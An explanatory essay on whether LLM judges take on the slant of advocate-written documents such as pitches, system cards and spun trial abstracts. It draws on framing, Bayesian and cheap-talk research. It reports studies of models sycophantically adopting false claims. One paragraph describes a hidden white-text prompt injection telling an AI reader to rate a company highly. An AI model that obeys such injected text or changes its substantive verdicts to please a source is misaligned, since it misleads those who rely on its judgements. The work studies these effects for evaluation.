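# Do language model judges absorb the optimism of advocate-written context?

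## What does it mean for a model to absorb an advocate's optimism?

People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read a document and judge how good the work is, how likely a plan is to succeed, or how dangerous a product might be. Very often the document's author hopes for a particular answer. Researchers have begun to ask whether the model's judgment takes on the author's slant, and how to distinguish that from the model learning something true from the document.

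Suppose a founder who sells scheduling software to dental clinics writes a two-page pitch. An investor gives the pitch to a model and asks for the probability that the company will be profitable in five years. The model outputs 70%. That estimate is based partly on facts, such as the company having paying customers, but the founder's confident tone, good writing and omissions may also have influenced it. The investor wants an estimate based only on the facts, but can't tell from a single number how much the presentation affected it.

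The model here is an *LLM judge*, a large language model asked to score, rank, forecast or assess risk. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), its output can be a score, a ranking, a label or a qualitative assessment, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Much of the research on such judges concerns tasks within AI development. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using them well, takes summarisation, safety alignment and data labelling as its representative uses. The dental pitch, by contrast, is *advocate-written context*, text given to the judge by, or on behalf of, a party that gains from a favourable verdict.

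*Absorption* is the part of the judge's shift towards the advocate's view that the evidence in the advocate's text does not justify. Let p₀ be the probability the judge would give before reading the text, p the probability it gives afterwards, and p* the probability that the evidence in the text supports. The whole shift is p − p₀, the justified part is p* − p₀, and absorption is p − p*. If p₀ is 20%, p* is 45% and p is 70%, the judge shifted by 50 percentage points, of which the evidence justified 25 and the remaining 25 are absorption.

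Finding p* is the hard part, because it depends on how far a careful reader should discount an interested party's claims. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a model's change of mind should be judged by the support available at the time rather than by the outcome, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can turn out true. Even if the dental company thrives, 70% would still have been too high. A judge that answered 20% to every pitch would absorb no optimism, but it would also be useless.

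### Three ways to slant a true account

Suppose that 40 clinics have signed up and 10 have since cancelled, and that monthly revenue tripled last year but has been flat for five months. The founder can leave a reader too optimistic without lying, by mentioning only the 40 sign-ups and the tripled revenue.

One way is wording. "Three in four of our clinics have stayed" and "one in four of our clinics has cancelled" report the same fact, so a reader can work out either from the other. Another is selection, as when the founder mentions the tripling but omits the five flat months. Every sentence is true, but the judge can't recover the missing fact from the text. At most, it can identify that recent figures are absent and consider possible reasons. Finally, the founder can assert the conclusion: "We will be the default scheduling system for dentistry." That sentence answers the question the investor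 put to the model, but it adds almost no evidence because the founder would have said it in nearly any circumstances.

A judge needs to translate slanted wording into neutral terms but can mostly ignore a bare assertion. Selective reporting is harder to handle, because the judge has to reason about what a founder with better news would have written.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) showed that wording can change people's choices even when the outcomes are the same. They asked students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. Another group, of 155, faced the same choice described in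 terms of deaths: either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people see outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and will gamble to avoid a loss when they would not gamble to increase a gain.

A *framing effect* is a change of judgement caused by wording when the facts stated are the same. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) defines it almost the same way for language models, as a change in the model's response when a question is phrased differently but the evidence stays the same.

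Researchers have disputed whether the two wordings of the disease problem state the same facts. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better in one wording than in the other. When he added the word "exactly", the gap between the two groups shrank from 58% against 26% to 59% against 43%. But each group had only about 38 people, and the shrinkage was not statistically significant. In the blog post *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson reported repeating the test with about 98 people per group and finding a strong effect even with "exactly" included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses the same word in a yearly classroom version, reported 63% against 25% over two years. The ambiguity does not seem to explain the result.

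There is still a broader objection that a framing effect can come from listening well, because people choose their words for reasons and a listener can learn from the choice. Shoppers rate ground beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat", possibly because they take "lean" to imply that the beef is leaner than usual. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of account with 1,593 participants, using sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which implicitly makes boys the standard. Participants who were better at picking up such hints were more likely to show the framing effect.

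That defence looks much weaker when the speaker is selling something. A disinterested reporter who writes "three in four have stayed" may be hinting that this is a good rate for the trade. A founder would write it whether the rate was good or poor, so the wording gives little information about which it is, and a judge that changes its estimate because of the wording is mostly absorbing the founder's optimism. Tversky and Kahneman's students also had a different task. They stated a preference between gambles, while the investor wants a probability, and two different probabilities from the same evidence cannot both be right.

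### The matched pair

The basic tool for detecting absorption is the *matched pair*, two versions of one document that differ only in the feature under test. For example, an experimenter writes the dental pitch twice, changing only the sentence about cancellations. The model judges each version in a separate session, so it never sees both. Because its answers vary from run to run, the experimenter repeats this many times, over many pitches, and averages the differences.

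This method doesn't require knowing p*. Both versions contain the same evidence, so p* is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction: (p₁ − p*) − (p₂ − p*) = p₁ − p₂. If the flattering version gets 70% and the plain one 58%, wording accounts for 12 points, whatever the right answer is. But if the right answer is 45%, both verdicts are at least 13 points too high, and this shared error can't be detected by comparing them.

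Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, applied the method on a large scale. To test for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, they asked a model in the role of a manager what percentage of a resource to allocate. The treatment version was identical, except that it first asked a question such as whether the manager intended to allocate more than 87%. They ran 30,000 such tests on 20 models of the time, covering 30 biases and 200 business scenarios with five variations of each, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

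Kim and colleagues built many versions of each case instead of two, and tested nine open models of modest size on them. On multiple-choice questions, every model did better when the question named the right answer (70–90% correct) than when it was neutral (55–62%). On yes/no questions, average accuracy was only 52–61%, close to chance, and each case had more than 50 versions, so their most striking result, that no model answered every yes/no version of any case correctly, is less informative than it looks.

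The method works less well for selective reporting. A pitch that includes the five flat months contains more evidence than one that omits them, so p* differs between the versions and even a perfect judge would give different answers. The experimenter therefore needs an outside standard, such as the verdict on the complete record.

Choosing a plain version for comparison is also difficult, because there may be no such thing as a neutral pitch. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, had the same problem with much simpler material. The study asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna, and measured how agreement changed when the user added "right?" to the end. The tag lowered agreement by 7 points on average compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", by about 1 point compared with a question that listed both candidate names, and by 17 points compared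 with "Should I go with Luna?" Much of the tag's apparent effect therefore depended on which question was chosen as neutral. For pitches, it is safer to compare a favourable version directly with an unfavourable one, or to try several plain versions.

### What absorption is not

A model may be optimistic about start-ups before it reads a pitch. If it gives an unnamed dental software company 60% with no pitch and 70% with one, most of the 70% comes from the model's own optimism, and the founder's prose added at most 10 points. Matched pairs deal with this fairly well, since the model's own optimism is present in both versions.

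*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the user it is talking to. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Perez and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as a bias that comes from training models on human approval. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) separate its substantive form, where the model's judgement changes, from its social form, where the model may only be warm. If a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad, the model can be courteous and still keep its own judgement by saying "I can understand why you like it, but it has important flaws." Replying "I also think it is excellent" would be dishonest and unhelpful. The substantive form is the one that matters for an LLM judge, and it is still common. Parikh found that when a user says "I've settled on Luna" before asking, agreement rises by 24 points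 on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

In the dental case, the user is the investor, and the founder is not in the conversation. It would be sycophancy if the model's score went up because the investor wrote "I've decided to back them", and absorption if the investor stayed neutral and the score went up because the founder writes confidently. The two are hard to tell apart when founders paste in their own pitches and ask for a score. An experimenter can separate them by varying the user's stance while holding the pitch fixed, then varying the pitch while holding the stance fixed.

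They may still share a cause. Shapira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models exam questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was correct, and varied who made the claim. The models also followed the false claim when it came from third parties, and did so far more often when the source looked credible than when it was the user. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, and not the user, made little difference, which is hard to explain as simply pleasing the user. But an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) similarly found that models defer more to "I believe" than to "They believe". The claims were one-line assertions about exam questions, so the results apply much more to an advocate who states the conclusion than to one who carefully words or selects facts.

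In the same experiments, some of what looks like resistance to slant is a general tendency for a model to keep its first answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also followed a credible source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of that source's suggestions corrected the model's own mistakes. A judge chosen for resisting slant may therefore also reject valid corrections.

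Hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, are a different problem. A founder could put a line in white type on a white page telling any AI reader to rate the company highly. This would exploit the model's tendency to follow instructions, and software that found and deleted the line would stop it. The same software would not remove "three in four of our clinics have stayed", because that sentence is true and written for ordinary readers.

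### Where models judge such documents

Absorption can occur wherever interested parties write more than anyone has time to read. Investors screen pitches, and medical regulators review evidence that manufacturers submit. The US Food and Drug Administration's page FDA and Super Intelligence (2026) describes AI tools designed to help its employees. In AI safety, the central document is the *system card*, in which an AI developer reports its own tests of a model's abilities and risks. Asking a model how dangerous a new system is, with the developer's system card as the evidence, recreates the dental case with higher stakes.

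Peer review is the best-documented example of real use. The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar a paper. The system read the authors' own PDF and assessed the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, using a code interpreter to check calculations and a web search to find related work. It gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

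The senior committee members who decided which papers went forward could read the AI reviews alongside the human ones. In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents called the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

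## How far should a favourable account move a careful judge?

In the dental example, the evidence in the pitch justified a move from 20% to 45%, so a shift towards the founder's view does not by itself show bias. According to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), almost all research on bias in LLM judges describes it by how outputs change when researchers alter inputs. This works when the alteration adds no information, as with a new typeface. An advocate's document usually contains some information, so the experimenter also has to know how large a shift it justifies.

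### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the justified shift. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence sounds.

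Suppose 30% of projects of a certain kind succeed. This *base rate*, how often the outcome occurs in comparable cases, gives starting odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The judge then learns only that a project's pitch is glowing. If 95% of projects that succeed and 80% of those that fail have glowing pitches, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of about 0.51, a probability of about 34%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 projects, 285 of the 300 that succeed and 560 of the 700 that fail have glowing pitches, and 285 out of 845 is about 34%.

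A more trusting reader thinks that only 20% of bad projects produce a glowing pitch, which makes the ratio 4.75 and the answer 67%. Both readers have applied the rule correctly, but they disagree about how often bad projects produce glowing pitches. Someone could settle that by collecting old pitches and counting. The trusting reader's figure has probably become harder to defend, since a chatbot can now write a polished pitch for a bad project in minutes.

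By the first reader's figures, only 15 of the 155 projects without a glowing pitch are good, so a lukewarm pitch should lower the estimate from 30% to about 10%. When nearly every founder is enthusiastic, a lack of enthusiasm is much stronger evidence than enthusiasm is.

A real pitch contains many pieces of evidence, and the judge can multiply their likelihood ratios together only if each ratio takes into account the pieces already counted. If a pitch mentions the same 40 sign-ups in the summary, the body and the closing paragraph, the judge should count them once. The founder's excitement about the sign-ups adds evidence only to the extent that it reveals something beyond the number.

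### Three passes, but out of how many?

Selective reporting can remove nearly all the value of evidence even when its wording stays the same. Suppose a system passes each of several independent safety tests with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.5 if it is unsafe. The developer runs three tests and reports three passes. A safe system passes all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The likelihood ratio is 5.8, enough to raise a reader's probability that the system is safe from 50% to 85%.

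Now suppose the developer runs ten tests but has room to report only three, and reports three passes whenever it has them. A safe system almost certainly passes at least three tests, but an unsafe one also does so 94.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06, so a reader who initially thought the system was 50% likely to be safe should end at 51%.

The reported results could be identical in both cases, so a reader who does not know which procedure the developer followed has to average over the two. If three tests and ten tests are equally likely, the ratio is about 1.6 and the reader should reach 62%, which is below the 68% midpoint between 51% and 85%. The figure is below the midpoint because developers who ran ten tests are more likely to have three passes to show, so the report itself is evidence that more tests were run.

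### A listener who reasons about motives

In both examples, someone had to supply the probability that an advocate would make a given claim if it were false. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) derives that probability from what the speaker wants. It studies *motivational vigilance*, which means adjusting one's trust in a statement according to the speaker's intentions and incentives.

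The model begins with the speaker's goals. Each action *a* that the listener might take is worth R_L(a) to the listener and R_S(a) to the speaker. The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

R_joint(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about personal gain.

To choose what to say, the speaker imagines a naive listener who takes words at face value, and works out how likely that listener is to take each action after hearing a statement *u*. The value of *u* is the average mixed reward of the actions, weighted by these probabilities. The speaker then chooses each statement with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so better statements are more likely. A larger β makes the speaker pick the best statement more reliably.

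Finally, the careful listener reasons backwards from *u* to whether the recommended action is good. The listener estimates how probable it was that the speaker would say *u* if the action were good and if it were bad, then uses the ratio of these probabilities, the likelihood ratio, to update with Bayes' rule. A listener who is unsure about the speaker's benevolence or incentives averages each probability over the possibilities.

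Suppose an adviser recommends credit card A over card B, and a naive listener would take the advice. One card is worth 1 to the listener and the other 0, with even odds as to which, and β is 4. Suppose also that the adviser is mostly selfish (λ = 0.25) and earns a commission worth 1 on card A. If A is the better card, its mixed reward is 1 and B's is 0, so the adviser recommends A 98% of the time. If B is better, A's mixed reward is still 0.75 and B's is 0.25, so the adviser recommends A 88% of the time. The recommendation is therefore only 1.1 times as likely when A is better as when B is. The table gives the probability that A is better, given the recommendation.

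| Adviser | No commission | Commission on A |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly selfish (λ = 0.25) | 73% | 53% |
| Mostly benevolent (λ = 0.75) | 95% | 89% |

The commission lowers the selfish adviser's credibility by 20 points and the benevolent one's by 6. With λ = 0 and a commission, the recommendation would always favour A to the same degree whichever card was better, so the listener should stay at 50%. In simulations by Oktar and colleagues, the listener likewise ignored a purely selfish speaker. Under the model, the listener should not believe the opposite of what a selfish speaker says, because that speaker is merely indifferent to the listener's interests.

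In one test of the model, 77 people imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending a credit card for a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes a larger version with 626 participants, which added recommendations of houses and medicines. People trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when the adviser was close to them. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and bonus, average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. But a crude rule that subtracts the incentive from the adviser's benevolence explained individual answers about as well as the model did.

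A second experiment, with 555 participants, separated the two explanations by using shared rewards. In the credit card version, for example, the person recommending the card split the bonus with the person who took it. A larger bonus now made people trust the advice more. The model predicted this, with correlations of 0.96 in all three settings, while the crude rule predicted an effect in the wrong direction in each.

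These are good results for the model, but the high correlations overstate its accuracy. The researchers fitted three of its parameters to the participants' answers in the first experiment and five in the second. They also excluded 83 people from the second experiment for not understanding that the rewards were shared, which removed some of those most likely to reason badly. Every participant compared the four bonus sizes directly, so nobody could overlook the incentive. The experiments show that people can reason well about a motive once someone has pointed it out. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since used the same model as a standard for language models.

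### Claims that cost nothing

Economists had studied self-interested speakers long before this, but they assumed that speaker and listener each anticipate the other. In "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what others now call *cheap talk*, statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. They found that the further apart the speaker's and listener's interests are, the less such statements can convey.

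Suppose a company's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The investor wants to rate it accurately, and the founder wants a rating 0.1 too high. The founder cannot credibly state the exact quality, because if the investor believed exact figures, the founder would add 0.1 to them. At best, the founder can send one of two vague messages. Founders below 0.3 say "modest" and the investor rates them 0.15, while founders above 0.3 say "strong" and get 0.65. A founder at exactly 0.3 would like a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no founder gains by switching messages. If the founder wants a rating 0.25 or more above the truth, even these two messages are no longer credible, and the investor should ignore what the founder says.

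Most founders seeking investment want the highest possible rating whatever the truth is, so a claim like "We will be the default scheduling system for dentistry" has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The statement that 40 clinics have signed up is stronger evidence, because an investor can ask for the contracts and a founder who invented them risks a fraud case. A pitch mixes both kinds of claim, so a careful judge can ask of each one whether the founder of a failing company could have safely written it.

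### What silence is worth

If advocates can prove some things, a reader can learn from what they leave unproved. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981. Suppose founders can show audited revenue growth, which investors grade from 1 to 5. A founder with a 5 shows it. Investors then know that a silent founder has at most a 4, so a founder with a 4 shows it too, to avoid being taken for something lower. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 2, until investors conclude that any silent founder has a 1. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, selective reporting would be pointless, because every reader would assume the worst about anything missing.

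It also changes the verdict on the ten safety tests. When the report had room for only three results, three passes gave the reader almost no information. If it had room for all ten, and the reader knows that the developer would have shown every pass, the reader can infer that the system failed the other seven tests. The likelihood ratio is then 5.8 × (0.1/0.5)⁷, or about 0.00007, which gives odds of more than 13,000 to 1 that the system is unsafe.

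The argument holds only if the reader knows that the advocate has the information and which way the advocate wants to push the verdict. The advocate must also be able to prove true claims but not fake proof of false ones, and disclosure must have no drawbacks. In practice, disclosure takes up space in a two-page pitch, and it may help competitors or break a confidentiality agreement. Any of these gives a founder with good news an innocent reason to say nothing.

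How much a reader should infer from a missing figure depends on how likely the founder is to have it. Suppose recent figures are equally likely to be good or bad, and founders always show good figures if they have them but never show bad ones. If 90% of founders have the figures, a reader who isn't shown them should lower the probability of good news from 50% to 9%. If only 30% have them, it should fall to 41%. Every company that sends invoices knows its monthly revenue, so when the dental pitch omits the last five months, a reader should suspect that those months were bad. A missing survey of patient satisfaction is much weaker evidence of bad news, because few small companies run one.

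Unravelling also requires readers who draw the inference. If enough of them don't, an advocate with bad news does well to stay quiet.

### How people handle one-sided accounts

Many people don't allow enough for the one-sidedness of an account, even when they know about it. Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky (1996) gave people the background to a legal dispute, then showed some of them one lawyer's arguments and others both lawyers' arguments. Everyone knew about this arrangement, and those who read one side could easily have guessed much of what the other lawyer would say. Yet their predictions of the jury's verdict clearly favoured the side they had read. They were also more confident than people who had read both sides, perhaps because one side's story leaves fewer questions unresolved.

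In *What You See Is All There Is*, the economist Benjamin Enke (2020) studied how people handle one-sided evidence when there are no lawyers and no persuasion. Participants estimated the average of a set of numbers, but the first number they drew determined which others they saw. Someone who started with a high number saw mainly other high numbers. Participants knew this rule and could have corrected for the numbers they didn't see, but a substantial share just averaged the ones they did. Further versions of the experiment suggested that many of these people never thought about the hidden numbers. The error was more common when the problem was more complicated.

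Cinema audiences seem to make the same mistake when money is at stake. Film distributors sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before its release, usually because the film is poor. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) compared 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10–30% more box-office revenue in the United States, and with disappointed audiences afterwards. If filmgoers had assumed that withheld films were poor, distributors would have gained nothing by withholding them. The comparison is observational, so the withheld films may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

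Readers can also fail to adjust for a speaker's incentive even when they are told about it. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2023) paired senders with receivers over disputed political facts, such as whether undocumented immigrants in Texas have a higher rate of violent felonies than citizens. Senders learned the right answer and chose whether to send a true or false message. Receivers then rated how likely the message was to be true. Some senders earned more when receivers rated them as truthful, and the receivers knew which ones.

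Paying senders to seem truthful made them send false messages 7.3 percentage points more often, a rise of about a third, mainly when the falsehood suited the receiver's political party. Thaler's receivers rated senders with and without this incentive as equally likely to be honest. But the incentive was harder to interpret than a sales commission. A bonus for being believed sounds like a reason to be honest, and a receiver has to think a step further to see that it rewards telling people what they want to hear.

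Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested an incentive closer to a commission. People estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up, and some of the advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When people were told about this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

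The sensible answers people gave about referral bonuses are consistent with these results, because the tasks differed in how much participants had to work out for themselves. People rating credit cards saw the bonus change from nothing to $1,000 and only had to decide whether it should raise or lower their trust. Enke's participants had to remember that unseen numbers existed and then estimate them. People in the jar experiment could see the motive but had to guess how many dollars of exaggeration to expect from it. A judge reading a pitch has to estimate both the missing facts and the size of the exaggeration, usually without being told what the founder stands to gain.

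### What a fair test needs

A test for absorption needs a reference answer that does not come from someone's impression of the document. The two readers reached 34% and 67%, and an experimenter who shared the second reader's assumptions would call a judge unbiased for answering 67%. The experimenter can instead construct the cases, as with the ten safety tests, so that every probability is known in advance, or use real cases with known outcomes. The outcomes of a thousand companies would be good evidence of what their pitches justified, though the outcome of any one company would be little evidence.

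Outcomes also allow a check that needs no reference answer for any single document. A careful judge's estimates should average to the base rate across all the pitches it reads. In the first example, the 845 glowing pitches should get 34% and the other 155 should get 10%, which averages to 30%. A judge that gave the glowing ones 67% and the others 10% would average about 58% over a set in which 30% succeed. The base rate has to come from the same pool, because the pitches that reach an investor may already be better than most. This check cannot separate the effect of the founders' prose from the model's general optimism about start-ups.

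Matched pairs keep the facts equal when the test is about wording. For selective reporting, experimenters usually compare the judge's verdict with the verdict on the full record. This can be unfair to the judge on a single case. If a system passed three tests out of ten, the full record justifies an unfavourable verdict, but a reader who saw three passes and knew only that the report had room for three was right to say 51%. The comparison becomes fair when the experimenter averages over many cases, good and bad, because a rational reader's errors from missing information then cancel out.

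Rating scales can distort even a well-designed comparison. If a judge gives the plain version of a pitch 4.8 out of 5, the flattering version can gain at most 0.2, so the judge looks immune to flattery. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised AI-written scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks, checked for this ceiling effect with a Tobit model, a regression that treats a score at the end of the scale as "at least this extreme". In one of its two experiments, the scenarios pushed 7 to 11% more of the participants to the top of the scale. The correction raised the estimated effect on one attitude from 0.49 to 0.53, so the ceiling had hidden only a small part of that effect.

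A judge that rarely uses the bottom of a scale can distort measured effects even when its rankings are sound. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments, ran its preregistered tests with one LLM judge and then repeated them with another. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the second judge rarely gave a score of 0, so the control conversations averaged 1.21, compared with 0.29 under the first. Every test subtracted the control score from the treatment score, so the inflated controls shrank some differences and reversed others. The two Claude models, which had the lowest control scores, had negative effects on all three dimensions. The second judge probably caused these reversals by applying one clause of the scoring instructions too widely. A judge that never gives a bad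 pitch the lowest score could hide the effect of flattery in the same way.

A good ranking is therefore not enough when the investor wants a probability. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit that collected more than 110,000 essay scores from LLM judges, makes the same argument about students. When a score decides who passes, a judge that ranks every essay correctly but marks them all too harshly is still unfair.

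One way to check a scale is to see how judges use it to score answers of known quality. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) did this with a five-point scale. Judges gave correct answers 3.91 on average and incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When the judges also had the right answer to compare against, the gap grew to 3.30. If flattering wording added 0.3 points, that would be almost a fifth of the first gap but less than a tenth of the second. However, judges who had the right answer already gave correct answers 4.90 on average, so flattering wording could barely raise those scores.

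The steps on a scale may also be unequal, so that moving from 4 to 5 takes more than moving from 2 to 3. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which cites the psychologists Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke, treating such scores as evenly spaced distorts estimates of an effect, and collecting more data does not help.

Probabilities avoid some of these problems, but they are bounded at 0% and 100%. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, review why comparing differences causes problems when the outcome is bounded, and consider ratios of odds as an alternative. Suppose flattering wording moves one judge from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 95%. In percentage points, the first judge moved twice as far. In odds, the first went from 1 to 1.5 and the second from 9 to 19, so the wording multiplied the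 first judge's odds by 1.5 and the second's by 2.1. To compare how much flattering wording sways each judge, an experimenter should choose pitches whose plain versions both judges place near 50%.

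## Do models rate a treatment higher when its trial report is spun?

Medical trials provide an outside standard for checking claims, which founders' pitches usually lack. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to a treatment or a comparison by chance. They also name in advance a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. By convention, a difference between the groups is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatments are equally good. When the primary result is not significant, the researchers still have to write the paper, and most of them had hoped for a better result.

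*Spin* is reporting that, deliberately or not, makes a result look better than the data support, through wording, selection or both. It does the most harm in the abstract, because many doctors read nothing else. Researchers whose trial failed may call the result "encouraging", put a secondary outcome first, or focus on a group of patients who did well.

Spin is common in trial reports. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, which found spin in 47–71% of abstracts, depending on the field. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* found it in 35 of 66 reports. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Of those 25 trials, 20 were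 reported with optimistic language and 12 with an emphasis on secondary outcomes.

### How far spin moved 300 clinicians

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) measured how spin affects expert readers. The researchers chose 30 published cancer trials with a non-significant primary result and spin in the abstract's conclusion, then rewrote each abstract without the spin. They kept each rewrite within 25 words of the original's length and replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A" and "comparator B" so that readers would not answer from prior knowledge.

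The readers were 300 clinicians who had run trials, published them or reviewed French grant applications. Half read an abstract with spin and half read one without, and none knew what the study was about. The main question was how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, rated from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports average ratings of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without.

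The clinicians rated the treatment slightly higher when the trial report was spun, by 0.71 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. They also rated the spun trials 0.59 points less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong even though they rated the treatment higher.

### The same abstracts, read by 22 models

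In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave all 60 abstracts to 22 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, along with smaller open models and seven trained for medicine. Each model answered the clinicians' five questions one at a time, on the same scale, with only a number.

On the benefit question, the models scored the spun version 3.38 points higher on average, nearly five times the clinicians' gap. The gap was 2.50 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash and 3.13 for GPT-4o. AlpaCare, a small medical model, had the largest gap, at 6.05. Medical training didn't help, since the seven medical models averaged 3.41 and the other fifteen 3.37.

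This comparison between people and models is closer than most because both got the same texts, questions and scale. However, each clinician read one abstract, while each model read both versions of all 30 in separate prompts. That makes the clinicians' figure less precise but shouldn't bias it. All 22 models had larger gaps than the clinicians' 0.71, but the smallest, 1.24 for BioMedGPT, is within the clinicians' confidence interval, and that model sometimes failed to return a valid score.

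Two other differences could make the models look worse than they are. Yun and colleagues told the models to answer without explanation, so they could not work through the statistics first, whereas a clinician could stop and think. The models may also have used more of the scale, which would widen the gap between their scores for the two versions even if they drew the same conclusions as the clinicians. The clinicians' averages were low for both versions, while GPT-4o Mini gave one pair of abstracts 7 and 3.

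The human figure also depends heavily on who is reading. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories*, asked an almost identical question of 900 people, mostly patients, who had read news stories about drug studies. Spin raised their ratings by 1.7 points for animal and laboratory studies, 1.8 for early human trials and 2.3 for randomised trials. The last figure is close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.50. News stories contain less data than abstracts, and the researchers had added explicit cautions to the versions without spin, so the texts aren't equivalent. Still, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that spin swayed these models more than it swayed trial specialists, not people in general.

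### What the rewriting changed

In the examples that Yun and colleagues print, the two versions of an abstract don't contain the same facts, so framing may not explain the whole gap.

One pair describes a trial of two drugs in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. Both versions give the same figures for the primary result, the time until the disease progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression in the two groups, was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. For this result, the versions differ only in wording. Treatment A "was as effective as" comparator B in the original and "was not more effective than" B in the rewritten version.

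But the facts in the rewritten version also differ from those in the original. It adds the time until treatment failed, which did not differ significantly between the treatments, and the share of patients who had died (35.4% with treatment A and 33.5% with B). It omits a favourable but non-significant difference in how many patients benefited, and the finding that responses typically lasted 19.0 months with treatment A and 10.8 months with B.

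In another pair, the two versions report different main numbers. The trial tested whether adding a new technique to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, would find more precancerous changes. The spun version gives the results for women referred with mildly abnormal smears, where the technique raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 14.4%. The neutral version gives the overall rates, 19.9% without the technique and 21.8% with it, a non-significant difference. This is the pair that GPT-4o Mini scored 7 and 3.

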